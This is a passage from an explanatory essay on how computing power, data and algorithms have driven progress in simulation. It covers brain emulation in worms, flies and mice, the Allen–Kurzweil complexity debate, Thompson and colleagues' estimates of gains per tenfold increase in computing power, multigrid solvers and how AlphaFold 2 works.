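| Proteome | Amounts of proteins as well | 10^26 | 51 |
| States of protein complexes | How the proteins combine and change | 10^27 | 58 |
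| Distribution of complexes | Where they are in the neuron | 10^30 | 77 |
| Single molecules | Random motion of each molecule | 10^43 | 164 |

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that one of the first three levels in the table would probably be enough. Computing demand varies by a factor of ten million across those levels, so someone who knew exactly how fast hardware would improve could still be wrong by more than forty years about when it would be fast enough. Only biological research can establish which level is needed, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list this as a central unresolved question.

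At the simplest levels, memory and the links between chips limit simulations of mammal brains more than calculating speed does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain in real time takes about 10^14 FLOP per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single new AI chip calculates fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the work has to be split among several chips, which must continually exchange data about which neurons have fired.

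### The worm whose wiring is known

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with around 300 neurons. In 1986, after some 15 years of work, John White and his colleagues published a nearly complete map of its nervous system. They cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced the neurons by hand. The map, which combined data from several worms, contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells. Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms.

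A wiring diagram and a fast computer have not been enough to reproduce this worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, combines the wiring with simulated muscles and a simulated body. The wiring and the recorded movements come from real worms. But experimenters have measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that carry current into and out of a neuron, so the modellers inferred many of the others from related channels in other animals. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals went only from the neurons to the body, and the worm could not follow a smell or learn. A newer model, BAAIWorm (2024), includes feedback from the surroundings and zigzags realistically, but it covers only a small part of what the animal does.

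The wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines a worm's behaviour. An electron microscope shows where two neurons meet, but not how strongly one affects the other, and usually not whether the effect is to excite or inhibit. Most of the worm's neurons also send graded signals instead of the sharp spikes that neurons in larger animals use. They also signal to neurons they have no synapse with, by releasing short proteins called neuropeptides that drift to them. By 2023 researchers had identified 461 pairs of a neuropeptide and a receptor that responds to it.

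Francesco Randi and his colleagues measured how much these omissions matter. They switched on individual neurons with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what they expected from the wiring, partly because of neuropeptides. Such experiments measure the connection strengths missing from the wiring diagram, but biologists did the first one only recently, and nobody has yet recorded 90 percent of a worm's neurons at once.

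Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modelling the worms' biology. The networks predicted the worms' brain activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. They contain no model of the senses or the body, so by the definition above they are simulations, not emulations.

### A fly brain with very simple neurons

The fruit fly has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet simple models of its brain have done surprisingly well. In 2024, after a large collaboration had finished mapping an adult female's brain, Philip Shiu and his colleagues published a model of the whole brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. (Shiu is also one of the authors of the brain emulation report.) Each neuron has only a voltage V, which drifts back to its resting value V₀:

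τ·(dV/dt) = V₀ − V

The constant τ sets how quickly this happens. If incoming signals push V over a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. Each time neuron j fires, it pushes the voltage of neuron i up or down in proportion to

s·n·c

where n is the number of synapses from j to i, s is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and c is the strength of one synapse.

The researchers had measured only one of these quantities, n, by counting synapses in the images. A learned model predicted s from the appearance of the synapses. They took τ, V₀ and the threshold from earlier studies and used the same values for every neuron. They also used a single c for the whole brain, which they adjusted until a known feeding circuit responded sensibly. The simulation left out gap junctions and neuropeptides. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the simulation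 correctly identified other neurons that respond to sugar and that a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted a circuit that makes the fly groom its antennae.

The model's success shows that some behaviour depends mostly on wiring. Feeding and grooming are easier to model from wiring because signals take short routes from the senses to the muscles. The model has no neuropeptides and its synapses cannot change, so it cannot simulate a fly getting hungry or learning to avoid a smell.

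Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network from the wiring of the fly's visual system and used training to adjust the unknown connection strengths until the network could detect motion in films. Many of its simulated neurons then responded like the real ones, although the group had not used recordings of those neurons. This method works only if the modellers know what the circuit is for, and several sets of strengths may perform the task equally well.

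### Rodents and the promised human brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate mammalian brains in detail. In 2009 he told an audience that building a human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union chose the Human Brain Project, which he led, as a flagship research project in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's management and narrow goals, and Markram lost control of the project after a review. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced brain atlases, medical models and shared computing services, but it did not simulate a human brain.

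Blue Brain's best-known result, from 2015, was a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, the outer layer of the brain, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team had measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of sample neurons but had no wiring diagram, so a program used statistical rules to place synapses where the neurons' branches came close to one another. The team sorted neurons into 55 types by shape, which makes 3,025 possible kinds of connection, and experimenters had studied only a small fraction of these. The simulated tissue produced realistic patterns of activity, but it was not a copy of any particular piece of brain and had no body to control.

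Larger runs have relied even more on statistical rules. In November 2025, researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Fugaku supercomputer. The institute had measured the properties of many types of neuron and how densely the main regions connect. Nobody has mapped the individual synapses of a whole mouse cortex, so the program had to generate them. The run showed that Fugaku, a computer from 2020, can simulate a mouse cortex with fairly detailed neurons. Other groups have run networks of much simpler neurons that are close to the size of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues class these runs as tests of feasibility.

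The shortage of data gets worse as brains get larger. The neuron counts below are rounded textbook values, and the rest comes from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 300 | Whole animal, several times | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
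| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny samples, in hospital patients |

Kurzweil expected effective models of the whole human brain by the mid-2020s. Computers have reached roughly the speed he thought they would need, but nobody has built such models.

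### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who founded the institute in Seattle, and Mark Greaves made the best-known case against Kurzweil's schedule in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They wrote, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), that understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more", because each closer look reveals more variation. They called this the complexity brake. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out their full argument, which is that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software could come from understanding the brain, copying it, or inventing something equivalent. They thought all three unlikely by 2045, because scientific insight comes irregularly and does not speed up as computer chips do.

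AI Impacts objected that nobody can tell whether progress is too slow without a way to measure it. Some measures now exist. The rate at which neuroscientists can record from neurons, counting both the number of neurons and how often the instruments sample them, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years. The cost of tracing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish, halving roughly every five years. Brain science therefore has exponential trends, but they are slower than Kurzweil's.

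But these trends measure the collection of data, while Allen and Greaves were writing about understanding, and on that the evidence is mixed. The first version of the minimal cell, in 2016, had 149 genes of unknown function, and JCVI puts the number at 92 for JCVI-syn3A. Progress was quick, but most of it came by 2019, when *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* counted 91 unclear protein-coding genes. A brake would produce such a slowdown, though the later count may just repeat the earlier one. The worm fits the argument well, since decades of study after the wiring diagram revealed a second, chemical network missing from the diagram, but the fly does not, because a crude model worked as soon as the map was available.

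Allen and Greaves were most clearly wrong about the third route, AI research. They saw no sign that it was improving fast, but within a few years it was, mostly through neural networks that were not copied from a brain.

### What the genome can and cannot provide

Kurzweil opened his response, in Uncommonly Brilliant's *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), by saying that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and ignored the replies already in Kurzweil's own 2005 book. His main argument was that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves thought, because its design has to fit in the genome. The human genome has three billion pairs of letters, or about 800 million bytes, and Kurzweil estimated that removing repetition would compress this to 50 million. He assigned half of those bytes to the brain and equated them to a million lines of code. He concluded that the brain must reuse the same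 patterns, and pointed to the cerebellum, which repeats a simple circuit billions of times.

Part of this is correct. An adult brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, and naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of all the connections would fill about 450 terabytes, 18 million times Kurzweil's 25 million bytes. The genome cannot contain such a list, so most of the wiring must come from general rules of growth, chance and experience. But emulating a particular person requires that list, or something close to it.

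The biologist PZ Myers criticized the calculation in 2010, when Kurzweil used it in a talk. *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* argued that the genome is data and the program is development, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, so a computer would have to simulate that whole process to get a brain from the genome. One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids. Its sequence takes up about 100 bytes, but biologists had to interfere with the protein and watch other proteins to learn what it does. In a second post, Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), Myers compared Kurzweil's method to counting a processor's transistors to measure the information in the software it runs.

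Kurzweil replied that he had used the genome to estimate the complexity of the brain's design, not as a recipe for simulating it, and that he expected the work to take two decades, not one. His first point answers the charge that he planned to run the genome like a program. NESS (2010), a sceptics' organisation, read him charitably as separating the brain's design from the memories stored in it, but objected that the design itself depends on interaction with the environment.

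The worm is evidence that a short description does not make a brain easy to simulate. Naming both neurons at each of its 5,000 chemical synapses takes about 10,000 bytes, less than many e-mails. Its genome has 100 million letters, or 25 million bytes before compression, the same amount Kurzweil allows for the human brain. Researchers have had the wiring list for forty years and the genome since 1998, but they still cannot reproduce the animal's behaviour.

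Myers also predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get back a complete account of its functions. He was right, and the unexplained proteins of the minimal cell show that this still can't be done. AlphaFold 2 did make great progress in 2020 on protein folding, which he had named as an unsolved first step. But Myers demanded too much detail when he claimed that nobody could simulate a brain without knowing exactly how RHEB works. The fly model contains no proteins and still identified the right feeding neurons.

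### Copying without understanding

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied instead that people can copy a thing without understanding it, so a good enough scan of a brain would let them build a working model. Allen and Greaves had already argued that a scan shows structure, while building a model also requires knowing how each part behaves. Cannon answered that scanners would come to capture activity as well, and mentioned functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in a living brain.

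That example has not held up, because fMRI cannot distinguish single neurons or spikes. Methods that can require opening the skull or genetically altering the animal, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep these methods from covering a whole mammalian brain for the foreseeable future. Mapping the brain's structure has no such limit, because researchers can work on preserved tissue for as long as they like.

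At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and harder to trace than those of a zebrafish. If the cost kept halving every five years or so, mapping a human brain would cost $1 billion in about seventy years. Recent software makes far fewer tracing errors, so the cost may fall faster. The images of one human brain would take up more than 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes, before compression.

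The worm shows that a scan alone would not be enough, but Allen and Greaves may have overestimated how much understanding a copy needs. It would need reliable rules for predicting a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules, but not a theory of thought or memory. Zanichelli and colleagues, who want more funding for such work, propose to learn these rules in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can map and record the same animal, and then apply them to mammals. New microscopy methods that expand the tissue can label particular proteins as well as show the wiring. If the rules carry over from one animal to another, copying will depend mainly on money and machines, but if each kind of neuron in each species needs its own experiments, the brake will apply to copying too. Nobody has yet used one worm's structure to predict correctly how all its other neurons will respond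 when a single neuron fires.

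## What a tenfold increase in computing power has bought

Models of cells and brains lack data, but in some other fields people have run useful programs on ever faster machines for decades and recorded how much the results improved. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected such records for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and oil exploration. Economists usually measure computing by how much companies spend on it, but a dollar buys far more computing than it used to, so the three researchers measured computing power directly. They found that each tenfold increase went with roughly the same improvement, so steady progress required exponential growth in computing power.

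### The production function

A production function is an economist's formula for how inputs become output. Thompson and colleagues used

Y = A·L^α·K^β·C^γ

where Y is performance, L is labour, K is equipment other than computers, C is computing power, and A covers everything else, including better algorithms. The exponents show how strongly each input matters. If γ were 0.5, four times the computing power would double the output. Labour and ordinary equipment changed little in these fields. The American weather agency NOAA, for example, had nearly 13,000 employees in 1997 and 11,000 in 2015. The researchers therefore attributed changes in performance to C and A.

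They also fitted a simpler formula, which gives their best-known results:

Y = a + b·log₁₀C

Here b is the improvement that goes with ten times as much computing power.

| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Improvement per tenfold increase | Variation explained | Yearly growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 49% | 95% |
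| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | 0.33 °F | 94% | 51% |
| Protein structure | GDT_TS score, from 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% | 145% |
| Oil (BP) | Share of exploratory offshore wells that are not dry | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 70% |

An Elo rating measures a player's strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score when the players meet. The chess data run from 1957 to 2019. A chess program that considers ten moves at each turn has to examine 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and 100,000 to look five. Each extra turn therefore takes ten times the computing power, which is the exponential growth described in the first section. The IBM team behind Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, had estimated a similar gain of 200 points per tenfold increase when planning its hardware.

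NOAA's average error in forecasting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Computing power grew 51 percent a year over that period, which amounts to about eight tenfold increases. At 0.33 °F per tenfold increase, the formula gives an improvement of 2.6 °F, nearly all of the actual 2.8 °F. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, a tenfold increase went with an improvement of 0.30 to 0.36 °F.

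GDT_TS measures how closely a predicted protein structure matches the one found by experiment. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers from CASP, a regular contest in predicting these structures, but found usable figures on computing power for only five systems. For oil, they studied how companies use computers to map underground rock from the echoes of seismic waves. BP's computing power grew from about 100 gigaflops (billions of FLOP per second) in 1999 to 20 million gigaflops in 2020. The gain of 43 percentage points excludes a downward trend. At constant computing power, BP's success rate fell by 14 points a year as the easier sites ran out.

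### If hardware growth slows

The simpler formula implies that an extra unit of computing power improves performance by

dY/dC = b / (C·ln 10)

so the same addition helps a machine ten times as powerful only a tenth as much. If computing power instead multiplies by a factor g every year, performance improves by b·log₁₀g a year. Growth of 38 percent a year gives chess programs 34 Elo points a year, but growth of 10 percent would give them only 10. If weather computers double in speed every two years, as the TOP500 total has done, a tenfold increase takes 6.6 years and three-day forecasts improve by half a degree per decade. If the doubling time rose to four years, they would improve by a quarter of a degree.

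This progress would have cost much more if hardware prices had not fallen. If prices stopped falling, each further third of a degree of forecast accuracy would require a machine ten times as expensive, and a whole degree would require one a thousand times as expensive. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the American economy, so at some point better forecasts would not be worth their price. They expect progress in many fields to slow for this reason as Moore's law fades. Buyers can also lose interest, as in chess, where the cost of the hardware peaked with Deep Blue and then fell.

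The formula cannot hold forever, even if hardware keeps improving. It predicts perfect three-day forecasts at about 10^24 FLOP per second, roughly 600,000 times LineShine's speed, and errors below zero at higher speeds. Since nobody can measure the atmosphere perfectly, each tenfold increase in computing power must eventually reduce the error by less than a third of a degree.

### How much of the improvement came from computing power?

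The "variation explained" in the table is the share of the differences in performance that the fitted line reproduces. It does not measure how much of the improvement computing power caused. Algorithms, satellites and programmers' experience improved over the same decades, so a line based on any of them might also have fitted well. NOAA's computing power grew so steadily that the calendar year alone explains 98 percent of the variation in its logarithm, so a line based on the year would have predicted the forecast errors almost as well.

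Thompson and colleagues argue that they can still claim causation because experts in these fields test the effect of computing power directly. NOAA can run a forecast with two hours of computing instead of one, see whether it improves, and use the result to justify buying a faster machine. Companies and agencies are also unlikely to have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that didn't help. These are good reasons to believe that computing power helps, but they don't establish that it helps by the amounts in the table.

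The researchers also ran a stricter test, comparing the change in performance from one data point to the next with the change in computing power. This removes any steady trend the two share. The estimate for Go fell only from 246 to 209 points, but BP's fell from 43 percentage points to 22. The estimate for chess fell from 242 points to 93, with a standard error of 55. For three-day weather forecasts the estimate fell to 0.21 °F, and longer forecasts showed no clear effect. The researchers note that the test is demanding because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

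Better software accounts for more of the progress in chess than the 88 percent figure implies. Thompson and colleagues measured computing power in positions examined per second, which rises with faster code as well as better hardware. They also cite a calculation that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single ordinary processor from 1994, whereas Deep Blue had 480 specialised processors. Better algorithms could thus have replaced nearly all of Deep Blue's hardware, which is hard to reconcile with factors other than computing power explaining only 12 percent of the variation.

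The protein result is weaker still. It rests on five systems, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from about 2 to 11 points. Two of the five are AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, which are learned models, so the method changed along with the computing power. The researchers had to estimate AlphaFold 1's computing power from that of another program.

They also report an experiment that kept the method the same but used ten times the computing power. The group behind Rosetta@home, which runs on volunteers' computers, used the extra power to generate more candidate structures for each protein. Scores rose by 0.003 for the hardest proteins, 0.008 for medium ones and 0.006 for easy ones. The paper describes these gains as 3, 8 and 6 percent, but the scores appear to run from 0 to 1, which would make them 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6 points out of 100. For the hardest proteins, the kind in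 the main analysis, the gain would be about a twentieth of the 6.7 points. Most of the 6.7 points therefore probably came from better methods, although those methods may have needed the faster machines.

The BP estimate has a different problem, which is that the company's computing power also grew steadily, so the benefit of faster computers is hard to separate from the trend towards harder sites. Taken literally, the estimate implies that the 200,000-fold increase added 228 percentage points to a success rate that cannot exceed 100 percent, while the falling trend took away even more. The result also covers only BP, although Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four companies. They sensibly dropped ExxonMobil and Total because they had too few data points, and Chevron because its recorded success rate often jumped between 0 and 100 percent from one year to the next.

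### Newer evidence

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the study. MIT News described it as a working paper in 2022, and Thompson and colleagues' research group lists it on its website without a journal.

The closest newer estimate of the effect of a tenfold increase comes from office work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or without AI. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, tasks took about 6 percent less time. But if that computing power had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about three times in ten. Random assignment makes the comparison between models fair, but it cannot fully separate the effect of computing power from that of better algorithms, because newer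 models tend to have both.

Merali also found that the benefit depended on whether the models worked alone or with people. On analytical tasks, a tenfold increase in computing power raised the average grade of models working alone by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale. When people worked with the models, the average grade stayed at about 4.35 whichever model they used. The best models scored higher than that alone, so their users had made the work worse.

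People matter in scientific computing too. *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025) covers five American research universities. The speed of the universities' own supercomputers explained 15 percent of the variation in publications, while spending on salaries for staff who help researchers use such machines explained 39 percent. In *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025), research that combined AI with supercomputers was more likely to introduce new ideas and be among the most cited than research that used only one. Both results are correlations. Richer universities can afford more staff and more computers, and the most promising projects may get the most computing time.

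### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Whether exponential growth in computing power has brought linear or exponential progress depends partly on how one measures performance. If one player's Elo rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points, counting a draw as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a lead of 200 rating points is expected to score about 76 percent of the available points, according to course notes from the University at Buffalo. The odds, meaning the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's, are 10^(D/400), where D is the lead in rating points. A lead of 242 points makes the odds about 4 to 1, and each further 242 points multiplies them by about 4. The table covers a chess program that starts level with a fixed opponent.

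| Computing power | Elo lead | Odds | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 times | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 times | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 times | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 10,000 times | 968 | 263 to 1 | 99.6% |

With each tenfold increase in computing power, the rating rises by a constant amount, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of points levels off. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), by Fogelson, Brown, Thompson and colleagues, makes this point about the 2022 results. At the historical growth rate of 38 percent a year in computing power, the odds would double about every three and a half years. But a tenfold increase only quadruples the odds, so the improvement is less than proportional on this scale too.

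Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, defends measuring chess skill on the Elo scale in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). In an earlier post there, he had used the steady rise of chess ratings to argue that exponential improvements in hardware do not always make AI improve exponentially. Some readers objected that he should have used the odds of winning. He agrees that the two scales make identical predictions, but considers Elo more natural because chess organisations adopted it long before this debate and divide players into classes 200 points wide. A contributor to the online discussion *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* prefers the odds. Players are like people putting raffle tickets into a hat, and a player with four times as many tickets as an opponent is four times as likely to win. Elo takes the logarithm of the number of tickets and adds arbitrary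 constants.

Fogelson and colleagues think that the right scale depends on what people want from the system. If they only want to beat the world chess champion, a cheap smartphone is good enough and a supercomputer adds almost nothing. If they want to beat other chess programs, more computing power can keep helping. The value of a lower error rate also depends on the job. A machine that makes a fatal error in 1 percent of steps finishes a 69-step job half the time. With half that error rate, it finishes a 138-step job half the time, but its success rate on a ten-step job rises only from 90 to 95 percent.

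This argument is weaker for weather and oil, because people already care about degrees and dry wells. But the data there do not settle the exact shape of the curve. Thompson and colleagues' production function, in which output is a power of computing power, explained 92 percent of the variation for three-day forecasts, against 94 percent for the simpler formula. For Go it explained more, 63 percent against 49, although percentages for a quantity and for its logarithm are not strictly comparable. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* describes the need for exponential growth as a departure from economic theory in its 2022 abstract, but as consistent with theory in its 2023 abstract. The practical difference between the two formulas is small, because the exponents are only 0.02 to 0.11. With the exponent for three-day forecasts, halving the error would take about 300 million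 times as much computing power.

Chess also has a limit on every scale, because no program can play better than perfectly. Felten imagines a player who makes a wrong move 1 percent of the time, in games of 50 moves, against a perfect opponent. The player gets through about half of the games without a mistake and draws them. That earns at least 25 percent of the points, which puts the player's rating no more than about 200 points below the perfect opponent's. In 2018 Felten cited an estimate that perfect play would be rated about 3,600. Thompson and colleagues put the best program of July 2021 at 3,547.

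## Better algorithms, and learned models that replace simulation

Better software could have replaced nearly all of Deep Blue's hardware. Scientists have made similar gains in simulation software, sometimes by lowering the scaling exponent. In recent years they have also replaced some simulations with neural networks trained to predict the results.

### How fast algorithms improve

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at logic problems, games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems such as staff scheduling, and machine learning. Some of her data came from tests of different programs on the same machine. In other cases she subtracted the likely contribution of hardware from the total progress. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. Measured in doublings, ten from faster machines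 would come with five to ten from better programs.

Grace's most dramatic example is simulating simplified magnets. Between 1970 and 1995, faster hardware sped this up a thousandfold and better algorithms a further ten-millionfold. But these numbers come from a 2004 report that argued for more spending on simulation, and she warns that its authors probably picked examples with fast progress. In regular contests for programs that solve logic problems, speed improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year. Surveys that chose their problems after the fact showed much faster progress.

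Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, reduced this bias by including every problem considered important enough to discuss in 57 textbooks, 113 problems in all. (Neil Thompson is also the first author of the study of chess, weather and oil.) They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with problem size. Nearly half of the problems had seen little or no improvement, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, typically because somebody had replaced an exponential-time algorithm with a polynomial-time one.

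The comparison with hardware depends on the size of the problem, since a lower exponent saves more when N is large.

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Share that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Grace found that progress was fairly smooth from year to year, while Sherry and Thompson found rare, large jumps. Both can be right, because programmers speed up their code in many small ways, but an exponent falls only when somebody has a new idea. A more serious difficulty is that Sherry and Thompson covered only methods guaranteed to find the exact answer. Most simulation methods, including DFT and local CCSD(T), are approximations, so the table provides little direct evidence about them.

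### Four ways to solve one equation

Poisson's equation describes, among other things, the electric field around a set of charges, and many simulations solve it at every time step. On a cubic grid with n points along each side, the equation requires the value at each of the n³ points to equal the average of its six neighbours plus a term for the charge at that point.

A simple program can start with a guess and repeatedly replace each value with the average of its neighbours. Errors that zigzag from one point to the next disappear after a few rounds. On a grid with n points per side, an error that stretches smoothly across the whole grid takes about n² rounds to fade, because each round compares only neighbours. A multigrid program does a few rounds and then copies the remaining error onto a grid with half as many points per side, where a smooth error looks more jagged. It repeats this on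 ever coarser grids until the problem is trivial to solve, then carries the corrections back to the finest grid. In three dimensions, each grid has an eighth as many points as the last, so a round on all of them takes 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + …, or about 8/7, times as much work as a round on the finest grid alone.

*Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing* (Keyes, 2008) lists how the best methods improved. The last two columns are calculated from its formulas, leaving out constant factors and using base-2 logarithms.

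| Year | Method | Growth of cost | Operations for n = 64 | Operations for n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Gaussian elimination | n⁷ | 4.4 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| 1950 | Successive over-relaxation | n⁴ log n | 1.0 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^13 |
| 1971 | Conjugate gradients | n^3.5 log n | 1.3 × 10^7 | 3.4 × 10^11 |
| 1984 | Multigrid | n³ | 2.6 × 10^5 | 1.1 × 10^9 |

At n = 64, the last method needs about 16.8 million times fewer operations than the first. That is 24 doublings, which would take hardware 36 years if its speed doubled every 18 months. The two methods are 37 years apart, so better algorithms contributed about as much as better machines, and the two gains multiply. At n = 1,024, the last method needs about a trillion times fewer operations, equal to 60 years of hardware growth at the same rate.

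The example overstates the gain from better algorithms, because it starts from the slowest method. Switching to multigrid from conjugate gradients would have gained a factor of about 48 at n = 64. M3D, a program for simulating fusion reactors, ran about five times as fast when its developers replaced an existing solver with multigrid. Multigrid also does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so it runs far below a chip's peak speed, as HPCG does. Keyes (2012) warns in *Missing Mathematics for Extreme-scale CFD* that methods are optimal on paper under the assumption that arithmetic takes the most resources, while on new machines moving data takes more.

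For fusion, Keyes also presented a plan for finding the factor of 10^12 that physicists needed to simulate the ITER reactor within ten years. Hardware would supply only 10^3 and software 10^9. The largest part, 10^4, would come from using a fine grid only where the plasma changes sharply, and another 10^3 from implicit time steps. An implicit program solves an equation for the state at the end of each step, whereas an ordinary one computes that state from the forces at the start. The implicit method keeps fast vibrations from growing, so the steps can be much longer. If each step takes a thousand times as much computation but the run needs a million times fewer steps, the whole run takes a thousandth of the computation.

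Implicit steps relax the limit on sequential steps that made a human cell impossible to simulate atom by atom. They work well for plasma because its fast waves hardly affect the slow instabilities that engineers worry about. They help much less with proteins, whose slow changes of shape depend on many fast collisions between atoms.

Past gains like these are a poor basis for forecasts. Writing down n³ answers takes n³ operations, so nobody can lower multigrid's exponent. Sherry and Thompson found that 34 percent of the known problems got a better algorithm in the 1970s and that the share fell in later decades, perhaps because many methods had already reached their mathematical limit. Progress can also speed up without warning. In 2013, Grace reported steeply diminishing gains in machine learning accuracy, just as neural networks with many layers were starting to transform the field.

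Progress in algorithms may also depend on hardware. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, suggests that programmers may always have plenty of decent ideas but need faster machines to try them out. If that is right, a slowdown in hardware would also slow algorithms, and we could not count on software to make up for the end of Moore's law.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape

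AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape without simulating the 5 × 10^11 time steps that folding can take. John Jumper and his colleagues at DeepMind described the method in 2021.

1. The program takes the protein's sequence of amino acids and searches databases for related sequences, mostly from other species. It lines them up so that corresponding positions share a column.
2. It also looks for measured structures of similar proteins, which serve as templates. It can manage without them.
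3. It sets up two tables of numbers, one for the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. Suppose position 20 has a positive charge in some species and a negative one in others, and position 85 always has the opposite charge. The two positions probably touch, since a mutation in one would then have favoured a matching mutation in the other.
4. A network of 48 blocks passes information back and forth between the tables. Part of each block compares pairs that form triangles, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C cannot be far apart.
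5. Another part of the network turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece, moves and rotates the pieces into place, and adds the remaining atoms.
6. The program feeds the result back in and repeats the process three times. It also estimates how reliable each part of the structure is.

DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists have been adding to since 1971. According to *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), the archive now holds over 200,000 measured structures of proteins, nucleic acids and their complexes. The American organisation that runs it has estimated that replacing one structure would cost about $100,000. At that price, replacing them all would cost some $20 billion.

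In the 2020 CASP contest, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS score of 92.4 out of 100, and 87 for the hardest proteins. Its typical error in placing the protein's backbone was about one angstrom, less than the width of an atom, compared with almost three for the next-best group. Once the search for related sequences is done, predicting a structure on one graphics processor takes about a minute for a protein of 384 amino acids and about two hours for one of 2,500. By 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had published predicted structures for over 200 million proteins.

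AlphaFold 2 needs the sequences of related proteins, and its accuracy drops substantially when there are fewer than about 30. It also leaves out much of what a successful simulation would show. Its steps towards an answer do not match the steps by which a protein folds. In 2022, Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane compared the intermediate stages of AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs with experiments on how proteins fold. The programs predicted the type of folding pathway less accurately than a trivial rule based on features such as the length of the chain.

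AlphaFold 2 also has trouble predicting how proteins move. Some proteins switch between two folds, and when Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold 2 on such proteins in 2022, 94 percent of its predictions matched one of the folds and missed the other. The program is also fairly insensitive to small changes in the sequence. Marina Pak and her colleagues found in 2023 that the changes in its output after a single mutation had little or no correlation with the measured change in the protein's stability. One would expect this from a program that relies on what a whole family of proteins has in common.

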